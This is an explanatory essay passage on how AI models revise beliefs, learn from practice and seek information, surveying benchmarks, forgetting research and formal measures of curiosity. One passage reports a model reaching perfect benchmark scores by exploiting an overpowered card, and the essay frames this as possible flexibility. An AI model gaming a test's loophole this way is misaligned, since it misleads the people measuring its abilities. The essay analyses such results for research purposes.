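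Two sets of logic puzzles gave similar results. On one of them, the models had answered only 63.1% of the original questions correctly, so some of their later errors had nothing to do with the withdrawal. But their accuracy still fell to 30.9% when the answer should have stayed the same and rose to 81.3% when it should have changed. The pattern reversed on a fourth task, which involved keeping track of a story as events happened. Models that answered directly were right 64.5% of the time when the answer should have stayed the same and 56.4% when it should have changed. The bias towards dropping conclusions is therefore common in these models but not universal.

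Letting the models write a short chain of reasoning before the second answer helped a lot. On the candidate task, it raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% in the cases where the answer should stay the same. In some of the remaining errors, the model reasoned as if a candidate that had lost priority was disqualified, and compared only the other two. Telling five of the models to look again at the remaining evidence helped much less, with an average gain of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks.

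All ten models were small and came out in 2024 and 2025. The largest, Qwen3-32B, has 32 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. Leading models now reason at much greater length before they answer, so the 46.7% is a poor guide to how they would perform. The study's design will stay useful for longer than its results, because it gives a model credit for changing its answer in half of the cases and for keeping it in the other half.

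Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested much larger models and much firmer beliefs. They tried to talk models out of five claims: that two and two make four, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The user never offered evidence against the claim. Some messages appealed to friendship or trust, and others argued that a language model cannot really know anything because it only reproduces patterns from its training. Later messages used the model's earlier concessions against it or criticised how it argued. The full script had 20 such moves, and Sokol and colleagues ran it five times for each model and claim.

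All eight models tested in October 2025 eventually gave way, usually within three to eight turns. Gemini and DeepSeek models accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after the user established that they were friends and that friends trust each other. The eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were harder to persuade. Some rejected the appeals to friendship and pointed out the contradictions the user was trying to set up, but they gave way to philosophical arguments. A typical model first conceded that its confidence was only a product of statistics, then that this included its confidence about the shape of the Earth, and finally that it could not say whether the Earth was round.

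These results are easy to overstate. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it did so in any of the five runs, so their count does not separate models that gave way once from those that did so every time. They also counted suspending judgment as giving way, along with declaring the Earth flat. They did not test people with the same script, and a tired person might also give way to end the conversation. All 16 models now have more capable successors.

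The newer models' mistake was to give in to the observation that their beliefs come from their training data. In the Bayesian formula, evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. This observation would be just as true if the Earth were flat, so it should leave the odds unchanged. It might be a reason to trust the training data less in general, but the user gave no sign that the data were wrong about the Earth's shape. According to Sokol and colleagues, the models held their position only when they had a rebuttal. People often keep a belief while admitting that they can't answer an argument against it, but the study found no model that did this instead of giving in.

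A model that never changed its position would get a perfect score in this study, just as a model that constantly tried new tools would do well in Ye's. Resistance to pressure by itself is therefore not evidence of flexibility. A model might have become better at recognising bad reasons, or less responsive to all reasons. Sokol and colleagues did not test whether the February models would still respond to good reasons.

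### Why a revision can spread too far

When a network changes its behaviour, it may lose behaviour it should have kept because of how it groups cases. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, propose that a network handles cases that are alike for a task through one internal component, which they call a lifted state. In their example, Snow White learns not to let the witch in, and later learns to let in a friend who is wearing the witch's clothes. If she treats "someone in those clothes" as a single category, learning to let in the friend means she will also let in the witch.

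In their simplified model, a lifted state has a value $\phi$ that all its cases share, and each case activates the state to some degree $a$. The state then contributes $a\phi$ to how the network represents that case. Suppose new evidence changes the value from $\phi_1$ to $\phi_2$. Suppose also that the activations of two cases differ by at most $\epsilon_1$ before the change and $\epsilon_2$ after it. If $\Delta v$ and $\Delta v'$ are the resulting changes in the two contributions, then

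$$\lVert \Delta v - \Delta v' \rVert \le \epsilon_2 \lVert \phi_2 \rVert + \epsilon_1 \lVert \phi_1 \rVert$$

For example, suppose the witch activates the state at 0.90 and the friend activates it at 0.85. If the value changes from 1 to −1, the witch's contribution changes by −1.80 and the friend's by −1.70, so the network's response to both changes by nearly the same amount. To exempt the friend from this change, the network would have to activate the state differently for her, use another state for her, or cancel the effect elsewhere.

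Park and Choi tested the idea on language models with a made-up rule about remainders in division. The models first learned the rule from examples that left out one subtype of case. They then received examples showing that this subtype was an exception, mixed with repeats of the earlier examples. Before seeing the exception, models often extended the original rule to the subtype, which was reasonable. But when they learned about the exception, they also changed answers that should have stayed the same. This happened both when the examples were used to update the weights and when they were only given in the context.

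The results fit the hypothesis but do not prove it, because Park and Choi observed the models' answers and did not locate lifted states inside them. They are also evidence against a simple reading of the Bayesian account. An ideal Bayesian learner would treat "the rule holds except for this subtype" as one more concept, and a few clear examples should make it the most probable. If real networks struggle with exceptions, they are doing something cruder than the formula describes.

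### Notes outside the network

Many harnesses replace the context with a summary when it fills up (compaction) and let the agent keep notes in files. The agent can then learn from experience as a forgetful person might, by writing down what worked and reading it later.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game to test how well networks change their behaviour. The player explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives, and a game takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent gets the full rulebook, so it doesn't have to discover the rules as in some other games. It usually plays ten times, and only the last two games count, so it can use the first eight to learn.

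Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better after as many as 30 games, and that all of them scored far below an expert who achieved 20 objectives. Newer models scored higher than their predecessors, but they did so from the first game. One persistent weakness was fatigue, which uses up a player's cards and ends the day. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, and a player who moves at random takes 3.5.

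Epoch AI also gave the agents a guide with an experienced player's advice, but they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later, more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect. So the agents played badly partly because their own notes were poor, and partly because they struggled to turn general advice into good moves.

In late July the organisation began to measure learning more carefully. Its new learning score was an agent's best score in the last two of ten games minus its best score when it had only two games in total. This separates agents that improve with practice from those that are good from the start. The models available at the time had learning scores of about zero or below. An outside audit that month found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. An agent that records a new lesson without deleting the old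 one may not act on what it has learned.

By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one of Epoch AI's experimental settings, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. Late in 2026, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The July finding was therefore accurate for the models of that time, but it poorly describes those that followed five months later.

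The comparison with people is less exact than the title suggests. Epoch AI recruited 15 people, 13 of whom finished, and measured their learning by comparing their first two games with the two that counted. People knew that their first games did not count, so they may have taken more risks in them, which would exaggerate their improvement. Epoch AI saw no sign in its records that anyone had failed to take the early games seriously.

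High scores can also come from a single discovery rather than gradual improvement. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure the slow accumulation of skill. But a player who discovers such a trick and changes her whole strategy around it is being flexible, so the ban makes the test narrower as well as fairer.

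An agent can lose abilities even when its weights stay fixed. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* (September 2026) contains 802 tasks and adds new tools, written procedures and helper agents to the harness in stages. Agents built on leading models sometimes failed at tasks they had solved before the additions. In the worst case, which involved extra helper agents, performance on the earlier tasks fell by 34.7%. The old tools were still available, but the agent had more options and chose badly among them.

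### Changing the weights

Notes work better for facts than for skills. A bookkeeper can write down that the payment system closes at noon, but would find it harder to write down how to spot a suspicious invoice. People learn such skills by practice. The obvious equivalent for a neural network is continued training, but two long-standing problems make this difficult.

Catastrophic forgetting occurs because training adjusts the weights to suit the examples at hand. If a network learns to recognise birds and then trains only on cars, nothing in the second round penalises a change that ruins its ability to recognise birds. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published an influential remedy called elastic weight consolidation. It makes a weight harder to change if the old task depends on it. When the network moves from task A to task B, training minimises

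$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \,(w_i - w^{*}_{A,i})^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the error on the new task, $w_i$ is a weight, and $w^{*}_{A,i}$ is its value after task A. $F_i$ estimates how sensitive performance on task A is to that weight, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. A weight with a large $F_i$ stays close to its old value, while a weight that task A barely uses can move freely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that networks trained this way could learn several Atari games one after another and retain much of their skill at the earlier ones. A simpler remedy, replay, mixes old examples with the new ones.

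A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) trained networks on a long series of small tasks, each of which involved telling apart a new pair of object types in photographs, such as two animals. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers would achieve. The later pairs were no harder. Dohare and colleagues preserved the ability to learn by continually resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values. Methods that protect old knowledge by restricting changes to weights do nothing for this problem, and could make it worse by leaving fewer weights free to change.

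Most developers of language models avoid both problems by changing the weights only between releases. The greater resistance to pressure that Sokol and colleagues found in February 2026 came with a new set of models, four months after the first. The higher opening scores on EBR-bench also came with new releases. The gains from practice on EBR-bench had a different source, since the audit found that summaries and notes were the only plausible way for agents to carry lessons from one game to the next. As of late 2026, the best evidence of lasting learning after release therefore comes from systems whose weights stay the same.

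Research on changing a network's weights has made progress on narrow tasks. Park and colleagues trained some of their small models on examples in which support for a conclusion was withdrawn, and the models became much better at keeping conclusions that were still justified. They improved mostly on the kind of task they had practised, with modest and variable gains elsewhere. A model trained on the candidates and their scores did not reliably apply what it had learned to logic puzzles.

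Extra training still has side effects. Park and Choi cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, made a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even though the new examples were harmless. Their own models still changed answers they should have kept, despite receiving replays of the earlier material. Replay reinforces a network's old answers but does not necessarily give it a separate place to store the exception.

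Some methods try to provide that separate place. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reported one for networks with a large bank of memory slots. When the network learns a new fact, the method updates only the slots that the fact uses much more heavily than ordinary text does. They measured forgetting with a standard set of general-knowledge questions. After ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, the model's score on these questions fell by 89%. It fell by 71% with a popular technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and by 11% with the new method, which taught the model just as many new facts. The model could have looked up these facts in its notes equally well, so the test doesn't show whether the method would work for skills that are hard to write down.

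## What counts as curiosity, and how it is measured

In the tests by Park and colleagues, the user gives the model new information by withdrawing a statement. Premises 3 and 4 are about information that nobody provides. Whether gathering it requires curiosity depends on what "curiosity" means, and people use the word for several different things.

### Behaviour, drive and value

Nate Soares distinguishes three meanings of curiosity in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. It can be a set of behaviours that help in understanding the world, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until it is explained. It can also be the drive that evolution gave people to produce those behaviours, or something people value for its own sake.

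Seeking information, feeling a drive to seek it, and valuing what is learned do not always occur together. An auditor who works through old supplier files because her contract requires it seeks information without feeling the drive. A man who spends his evenings looking up former classmates, and wishes he could stop, has the drive but does not value what he learns. An exhausted astronomer may feel no urge to look at another star but still value astronomical knowledge enough to leave her savings to an observatory.

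Information-seeking is the behaviour of choosing actions partly for what they will reveal, whatever the motive. A curiosity drive is a motive, built in or learned, that makes finding things out rewarding apart from any further goal. Premise 3 requires only information-seeking. Premise 4 adds a great deal to this if "some form of curiosity" means a drive, but little if it means more of the same behaviour. Soares complains that people argue that an AI will seek information and then conclude that it will value discovery as they do.

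*The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) describes a common view among psychologists that information-seeking counts as curiosity only if the motive is internal. A gambler who pays to learn how a bet will turn out before choosing it is not curious in this sense. But observers often cannot tell what the motive is. Monkeys will work at a colour task for the chance to look around, perhaps because they enjoy looking, or perhaps because they suppose they will see something useful. Kidd and Hayden therefore use a looser definition, a "drive state for information", and leave open what motivates it.

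An animal's skill at seeking information does not show that it enjoys doing so. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. On a new patch of ground, it searches nearby for about fifteen minutes, then makes long, directed moves elsewhere. Kidd and Hayden report that this strategy balances finding food against learning where food is, and that three neurons could plausibly control it.

Better evidence of a drive comes from people who risk pain for information they cannot use. In *Knowledge and surprise* (2023), the philosopher Jennifer Nagel describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan in which people waited in a room with a box of trick pens. Ten pens with red stickers always gave a painful shock, ten with green stickers never did, and ten with yellow stickers might or might not. People clicked more yellow pens than red and green together. Nagel points out that boredom alone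 does not explain this, since anyone who wanted variety could have alternated between red and green.

### Conflict and gaps

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne did much of the early experimental work on curiosity. In *Curiosidad y exploracion*, a translation of a 1966 article, Berlyne (1970) defined curiosity as the discomfort an animal feels when it lacks the information it needs to choose between incompatible responses. The discomfort makes the animal explore until it gets the information. Berlyne found that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity all provoke exploration. These properties depend on a comparison (a drawing is novel only to someone who has not seen it before), and he suspected that they all work by causing conflict between incompatible reactions.

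In one pair of experiments, he showed people a quotation with two or three possible authors. Beside each name stood the number of schoolteachers, out of a hundred, who had supposedly chosen that author. People were more curious when there were three names than two, and when the teachers' votes were more evenly split. Both changes increase uncertainty, which information theory measures by entropy:

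$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. The result is 1 bit for two equally likely authors, 1.58 bits for three, and 0.47 bits for two authors with probabilities of 90% and 10%.

Uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, because people are most uncertain about things they have never heard of and seldom care about them. When Berlyne let people choose among questions about invertebrates, they were most curious about the animals they knew best. His theory allows for this by making conflict depend on how strongly the rival answers come to mind as well as on how evenly they compete. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, write it as

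$$C \propto \bar{E} \cdot H$$

where $C$ is curiosity and $\bar{E}$ is the average strength of the responses. They give the example of asking which planet is the hottest. Suppose that all eight planets occur to a beginner with a strength of 0.1 each. Her entropy is 3 bits, so the product is 0.3. Someone who remembers that it is either Venus or Mercury, with a strength of 0.8 each, has only 1 bit of uncertainty but a product of 0.8. An astronomer thinks only of Venus, and her product is zero. Curiosity rises and then falls as knowledge grows, a pattern that many experiments have found.

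Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, also treated curiosity as an unpleasant feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in what they know. He wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but brief, why it goes with impulsiveness, and why the answer so often disappoints. Ten and colleagues show that a later version of his theory has the same form as Berlyne's, but uses how much attention a person gives the question where Berlyne's uses the strength of the responses. Kidd and Hayden cite a trivia experiment that fits both theories. People with moderate confidence in their answer were the most curious, and they would even pay to see the right answer, although they could have had it free after the session.

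These theories fit the bookkeeper badly because she read the old supplier files with no particular question in mind, so she had no gap to notice. Berlyne called such behaviour diversive exploration, a search for a suitable amount of novelty or variety from any source. He thought its causes had nothing to do with curiosity. His evidence included an experiment in which people saw two patterns and then chose one to see again. After a second or less, they tended to choose the more complex pattern, which they had not had time to take in, but after three seconds or more they preferred the simpler one. The reading that premise 4 describes would not count as curiosity under Berlyne's definition, so the premise needs a broader one.

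### Random trials, novelty and polite questions

Some behaviour looks curious but isn't aimed at finding anything out. The simple learner that acts at random one time in ten explores, but its random choices ignore what it already knows. In the game with ten levers, it would keep trying levers it had already found empty.

*Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (Peterson and Verstynen, 2022) compares directed and random search in a simulation. Each option showed one of two colours with a fixed probability, and the only aim was to learn about the options. An agent that always chose the option it expected to learn most from gathered more information, in less time, than an otherwise identical agent whose choices were slightly random.

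Novelty-seeking is directed, but not necessarily towards knowledge. A shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in an order that nobody has ever seen, yet knowing that order doesn't help you predict the next shuffle. People are drawn to novelty even when it is uninformative. In a gambling task that Kidd and Hayden describe, players had to learn which of four pictures paid best, and they favoured unfamiliar pictures although unfamiliarity had no bearing on the payoff. *Boredom and curiosity*, a review of research on both states, makes a distinction similar to Berlyne's. It describes boredom as a push away from monotony towards almost any richer source of information, and curiosity as a pull towards whatever fills a specific gap.

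Nagel notes that much conversation has no obvious practical purpose, and wonders whether people who ask questions are mapping what others know, as a rat maps its surroundings. In ordinary conversation, listeners say "oh" more than once a minute, usually to signal that they have just learned something. But a question can also be mere courtesy. A colleague who asks about your weekend may have already seen the photographs and may not listen to the answer. If she were curious, she would tend to ask about things she did not know, and the answers would affect what she said or did next. Both checks also apply to language models. They learned to write from text full of courteous questions, so a question at the end of a reply is weak evidence that the model would use the answer.

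### Surprise, learning progress and information gain

Researchers who want to build or measure curiosity must quantify what an agent gets from an observation. Three measures are common. In the formulas below, $o$ is the observation and $h$ is the agent's history up to that point.

Surprise, or prediction error, is larger the less probable the agent thought the observation was:

$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 p(o \mid h)$$

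An event with probability one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and an event with probability 1 in 1,024 carries 10.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed learning progress in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others developed it. It is the improvement in the agent's ability to predict the observation once it has learned from it:

$$\text{learning progress} = \log_2 p_{\text{after}}(o) - \log_2 p_{\text{before}}(o)$$

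Information gain measures how far the observation shifts the agent's beliefs about the fixed but unknown facts of its environment, which the formula calls $\theta$:

$$\text{information gain} = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid h, o)\, \log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid h, o)}{p(\theta \mid h)}$$

The difference between them matters most when part of the world is random. For example, an agent might be in a room with a screen and a closed box. Each time the agent looks at the screen, it shows a new coin flip, and the agent already knows that the coin is fair. The box holds an object that is equally likely to be red or blue and never changes colour.

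Each look at the screen gives the agent $-\log_2 \tfrac12 = 1$ bit of surprise. It gives no information gain, because the agent's beliefs about the coin don't change, and no learning progress, because the next flip is as hard to predict as the last. The first look into the box also gives 1 bit of surprise, but it raises the probability the agent assigns to the true colour from one half to 1. The information gain is therefore $\log_2 \frac{1}{1/2} = 1$ bit too, and later looks give no surprise, information gain or learning progress.

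Each measure can be used as an intrinsic reward, which is a training signal computed from what the agent learns or observes rather than from success at a task. An agent rewarded for surprise may open the box once, since the first look gives as much reward as a coin flip. After that, only the screen gives any reward, so the agent will watch it forever, a failure researchers call the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for information gain will open the box and then leave.

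The screen is worth some attention if the agent does not know that the coin is fair. Suppose the agent believes the coin is equally likely to be fair or to be loaded so that it lands heads nine times in ten. The agent then expects heads with probability 0.7. The table gives the average number of bits from each kind of look.

| What the agent looks at | Surprise | Learning progress | Information gain |
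|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, coin known to be fair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Box, first look | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Box, later looks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen, coin possibly loaded, first look | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the coin is loaded, so its observations can yield at most 1 bit of information gain in total, on average. It would watch for a while and then lose interest.

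Learning progress is often more practical, because an agent can estimate it by checking whether its performance is improving, without listing every fact about its environment. It also helps explain why people prefer partly familiar subjects. If skill $b$ grows along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, its rate of growth is proportional to $b(1-b)$, which is greatest at one half. An agent that seeks progress will therefore choose tasks it has half learned. If each hour of practice instead removes the same share of what remains to be learned, growth is proportional to $1-b$, and the agent will choose whatever it knows least about. Ten and colleagues conclude that the preference for partly familiar subjects is a side effect of seeking progress and will not appear everywhere.

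An agent that simply prefers tasks with middling success would keep choosing to watch a noisy TV, which Ten and colleagues describe as a screen that switches at random between black and white. However long the agent practises guessing the colour, it will be right about half the time, so the task always looks half learned. Tracking progress avoids this trap, but progress is hard to measure when performance depends partly on luck. If the agent guesses in blocks of 20, its score will typically differ by about 16 percentage points from one block to the next by chance alone, which could easily be mistaken for learning. Blocks of 2,000 guesses reduce the typical difference to 1.6 points, but the agent then needs thousands of guesses to find out that there is nothing to learn.

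Peterson and Verstynen add a threshold they call boredom. Their agent stops exploring something once it yields less learning than this threshold. They measure learning by how much the agent's memory changes, and assume that these changes eventually die down. A memory that stored every coin flip would never stop changing, so the threshold works only for an agent that can avoid recording noise.

Information gain similarly depends on what someone chooses to include in $\theta$. If $\theta$ includes only the coin's bias, the screen is noise once the bias is known, but if it also includes what the screen showed at noon, looking at noon gains a full bit. Whether a particular yellow pen is live is a fixed fact about that pen, so clicking it gains information even though nobody in the experiment could use the answer. Information gain does not measure usefulness, so a bit about the colour of a box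 counts as much as a bit about which door is the fire exit.

### Curiosity rewards from an in-context learner

To calculate information gain, an agent has to consider every possible environment and revise the probability of each, which is rarely feasible outside small problems. Calculating learning progress for a neural network has usually meant updating its weights after each observation, which is slow. In June 2026, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues asked in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* whether in-context learning could replace these calculations.

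The method trains a predictor network on many environments and then freezes it, so the predictor learns about a new environment only through its context. A second network chooses actions, and its training reward is computed from the predictor's forecasts. The reward can also include a comparison between those forecasts and the ones the predictor makes without a particular observation in its context.

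Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for an ideal predictor, average surprise splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{surprise}] = \text{information gain} + H(o \mid h, \theta)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew $\theta$, so learning cannot remove it. For the screen with the possibly loaded coin, the 0.88 bits of surprise consist of 0.15 bits of information gain and 0.73 bits of noise.

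They therefore propose a different reward, which asks how much an observation helps with predicting everything that comes later. If $\rho$ is the predictor and $h_{t'}$ the history before step $t'$, the reward for the observation at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \left[\log_2 \rho(o_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log_2 \rho(o_{t'} \mid h_{t'} \text{ without } o_t)\right]$$

where $T$ is the last step. A fair coin flip earns nothing, because leaving it out makes no later flip harder to predict.

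However, an observation can improve later predictions without teaching the agent anything about how its environment works. Suppose it is either sunny or rainy, the weather changes each day with probability 0.1, and the agent already knows this. If it looks out of the window today, its uncertainty about tomorrow is 0.47 bits. If it last looked yesterday, there is a 0.18 chance that tomorrow's weather will differ from what it saw, and its uncertainty is 0.68 bits. The agent can therefore receive a reward of about 0.21 bits for each look forever, as it could from a noisy TV, while gaining no information about the rule.

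Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for any reward of this general type, there is some environment in which its average differs from information gain, whatever finite number of the predictor's forecasts it uses and however it combines them. For example, an agent might face two regions. In one, the weather is known to change overnight with probability 0.25. In the other, that probability is either 0.05 or 0.45, and the agent does not know which. On the first night, the agent expects a change with probability 0.25 in both regions, so a reward based on that forecast has the same average in both. But the agent has nothing to learn in the first region, and gains 0.17 bits on average in the second. A reward that covers more nights could distinguish these two regions, but Elmoznino and colleagues show how to construct another pair with the same problem. Any of these rewards may still match information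 gain in other environments.

A reward could avoid the theorem by counting only improvements in forecasts of distant days. Today's weather has almost no direct bearing on the weather three months from now, so if seeing it improves the agent's forecast for then, the agent must have learned something about the rule. The reward would equal information gain exactly only if it skipped an unlimited number of days and then covered an unlimited number after that. Elmoznino and colleagues consider this impractical because current networks are poor at predicting across long stretches they have not seen.

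The result is much better in what statisticians call experimental design, where the outcome of an action depends on the action and on $\theta$, but not on the current state. In the lever game, for example, whether lever 7 pays does not depend on which lever the player pulled last. One outcome can therefore help to predict later ones only by revealing which lever is good, which removes the kind of false credit given to the weather. The reward still undervalues late observations, because they have few later predictions to improve, and the last observation gets no reward at all. For any given observation, this error vanishes as the sequence gets longer.

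Learning progress is also easy to calculate in this setting, because the predictor only has to estimate how likely the same result would be if the agent repeated the action. In a changing environment, the first action may have altered the state, so repeating it would be a different experiment. Learning progress tends to overstate information gain, as it does for the possibly loaded coin in the table. The reward based on later predictions understates it, so the true value lies between the two.

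Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three environments of this favourable kind. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, an agent rewarded for surprise did about as well as one trained directly on the task, because the ordinary game has no noise. They then added an "evil" colour, which the game replaced with a random one before scoring each guess. The agent rewarded for surprise now did worse than one that guessed at random, while agents trained on the other two rewards still did well. The same happened when agents had to learn the rules for combining stones and potions. In the third environment, agents measured an unknown function on a chequered map where some squares gave noisy readings, and those rewarded for surprise again did worse than those that chose at random.

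Elmoznino and colleagues used small networks as predictors in these experiments, and trained a separate one for each environment on the results of random actions. As the agent gets better at choosing informative actions, its observations look less like that training data, and the predictor may become unreliable. Large language models are trained on far more varied data, but Elmoznino and colleagues cite evidence that these models are often poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign do not match how often things happen. An agent trained on a poorly calibrated model's surprise would earn extra reward wherever the model predicts poorly, even when there is nothing to learn.

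## Whether a competent system must seek information

Surprise, learning progress and information gain do not measure whether an agent can use what it learns. Premise 3 is about information that a system needs to do well, so testing it requires a measure of how much learning something before deciding is expected to improve the results. Decision theorists call this the value of information.

### What a trial is worth

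Suppose an agent can make an observation $o$ before it chooses a course of action $a$, and let $U$ be its total reward. Then

$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

The first term is what the agent expects to earn if it makes the observation and then chooses the action that seems best. The second is what it expects to earn if it has to choose without observing. The difference cannot be negative, because the agent can always ignore what it sees, and it is zero if no possible observation would change the agent's choice. Whatever the agent loses by making the observation must be subtracted from this difference.

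For example, a player has ten rounds and two options. The safe option pays 0.5 per round. She has never tried the other, which has a 0.4 probability of being the kind that pays 1 every round and a 0.6 probability of being the kind that always pays 0. If she never tries it, she earns 5. If somebody told her which kind it was before the first round, she would earn 10 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6, or 7 on average, so the information is worth 2 to her.

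Without an informant, she can find out by trying the option once and then choosing the better one. There is a 0.6 chance that this costs her the 0.5 she would have earned in that round, which takes 0.3 off the average:

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (0 + 9 \times 0.5) = 6.7$$

With $n$ rounds left, a trial changes her expected total by $0.2n - 0.3$. It adds 1.7 with ten rounds left and 0.1 with two. With one round left it subtracts 0.1, so the trial is not worth making. The information gain is 0.97 bits in all three cases, so she can't use it to decide when to stop experimenting.

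A player who always takes the safe option will never notice that she is missing anything, because that option gives exactly the reward she expected. Premise 3 depends on situations like this, in which the agent's own choices determine what it finds out. A weather forecaster, by contrast, learns whether it rained whatever she predicted, so she can improve for years without seeking information.

### Choosing what to learn from

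*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) applies the idea of a trial to training itself by treating the choice of training data as exploration, even for a network that learns from text and takes no actions. A fixed dataset is always incomplete and goes out of date. A fixed simulator has the same limits, because an agent can try unusual actions in it but will never encounter anything its designers left out.

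Collecting new data does not solve the problem if the system's habits determine what it collects. Jiang and colleagues imagine a virtual assistant that shops on the web and often finds good deals on Amazon. It therefore visits Amazon more, its developers retrain it on those visits, and it gets better at using Amazon, until it never looks at any other shop. Training has then settled on weights $\theta^*$ that satisfy

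$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[L(Z, \theta)\big]$$

Here $Z$ is a piece of training data, $L$ is the error on it, and $D(\theta^*)$ is the mix of data that a system with weights $\theta^*$ collects. These weights are the best for the data they produce, so further training changes nothing, no matter how much cheaper the other shops are. The player who always takes the safe option is stuck in the same way.

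Jiang and colleagues conclude that intelligence becomes increasingly general if and only if exploration continues without limit. They count one model as more general than another if it reaches a minimum standard on more tasks and does at least as well on the tasks the other already handles. An increasingly general intelligence is a system that keeps improving in this sense. Jiang made the argument more plainly in *Software²*, a 2023 piece in The Gradient, where he said that a system without continual exploration cannot "by definition" be an increasingly general intelligence.

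The argument depends largely on the definition. A system could stop improving and still perform well across many domains, which is all that general competence requires. The argument is more persuasive when the world is changing. An assistant that learned to shop on the websites of 2022 and then stopped learning would get worse at it every year.

The Future Learning Collective (2022) reached a similar view in *Prospective Learning*, drawing on research on animals as well as machines. Its members argue that most theories of learning assume the future will resemble the past, although the problems that matter most to an animal, such as escaping an unfamiliar danger, are rare and new. They say learning for an uncertain future requires four things: continual learning, built-in constraints that narrow the possible solutions, curiosity, and knowledge of causes. By curiosity they mean seeking information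 the learner expects to be useful later.

They also point out that, in favourable cases, a learner that chooses its own questions needs only about $\ln n$ examples, while one that takes whatever comes needs $n$. Suppose that invoices at the bookkeeper's firm range from $1 to $1,024 in whole dollars, and that those above some limit need a second signature. She can find the exact limit with ten yes-or-no questions if each one halves the remaining range. If she instead waits for invoices of random amounts to come back, she needs about 1,500 on average, because she has to see both of the amounts, a dollar apart, on either side of the limit.

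The speed-up is much smaller when questions cannot divide up the possibilities like this. In the game with ten levers, a player who tries them in order finds the good one after 5.5 pulls on average, compared with 10 for a player who picks at random each time. The speed-up also doesn't prove that seeking is necessary, since the patient bookkeeper eventually succeeds too. It matters most when examples are scarce or mistakes have serious consequences.

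Better reasoning can reduce the number of trials but often can't replace them. A perfect reasoner who knows only that the untried option is good with probability 0.4 will correctly calculate that a trial is worthwhile, but she will still have to try the option to learn whether it is good. An accurate simulation would make the trial unnecessary, but someone must already have learned enough about the option to build the simulation.

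### When seeking does not pay

Gwern Branwen, in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, disputes the idea that curiosity has any special status. Branwen, who writes about AI and statistics, first posted the argument as a comment on Soares's essay *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He thinks that training will produce curiosity where it increases reward and not otherwise, and that it increases reward only under certain conditions:

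- The environment contains things that evolution or training could not have dealt with in advance, but is not so unpredictable that knowledge of it is worthless.
- The agent can use what it learns to get more reward. Plants cannot, and they are never curious.
- The agent lives long enough to recover the cost of learning. Branwen notes that the young are much more curious than the old.
- The agent remembers what it found.

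These conditions apply to information-seeking whatever its motive, as the game with two options shows. If chance decided separately in each round whether the untried option paid, the player would learn nothing about later rounds by trying it, and the safe option would always be the better bet. If a contract bound her to the safe option, she could not act on the answer. If only one round were left, she would have no time to benefit from the answer, and if she forgot the result immediately, she would gain nothing from having risked her 0.5.

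Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested conditions much like these. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to choose among three slot-machine arms whose odds stayed the same for a while and then changed. The training rewarded only winnings, with no bonus for exploring. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a player who knows the odds scores 1. The model scored 0.70 when the odds lasted 30 rounds on average, 0.33 when they lasted three, and 0.04 when they changed every round. Cutting its context from 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to 32 also lowered the score to about zero.

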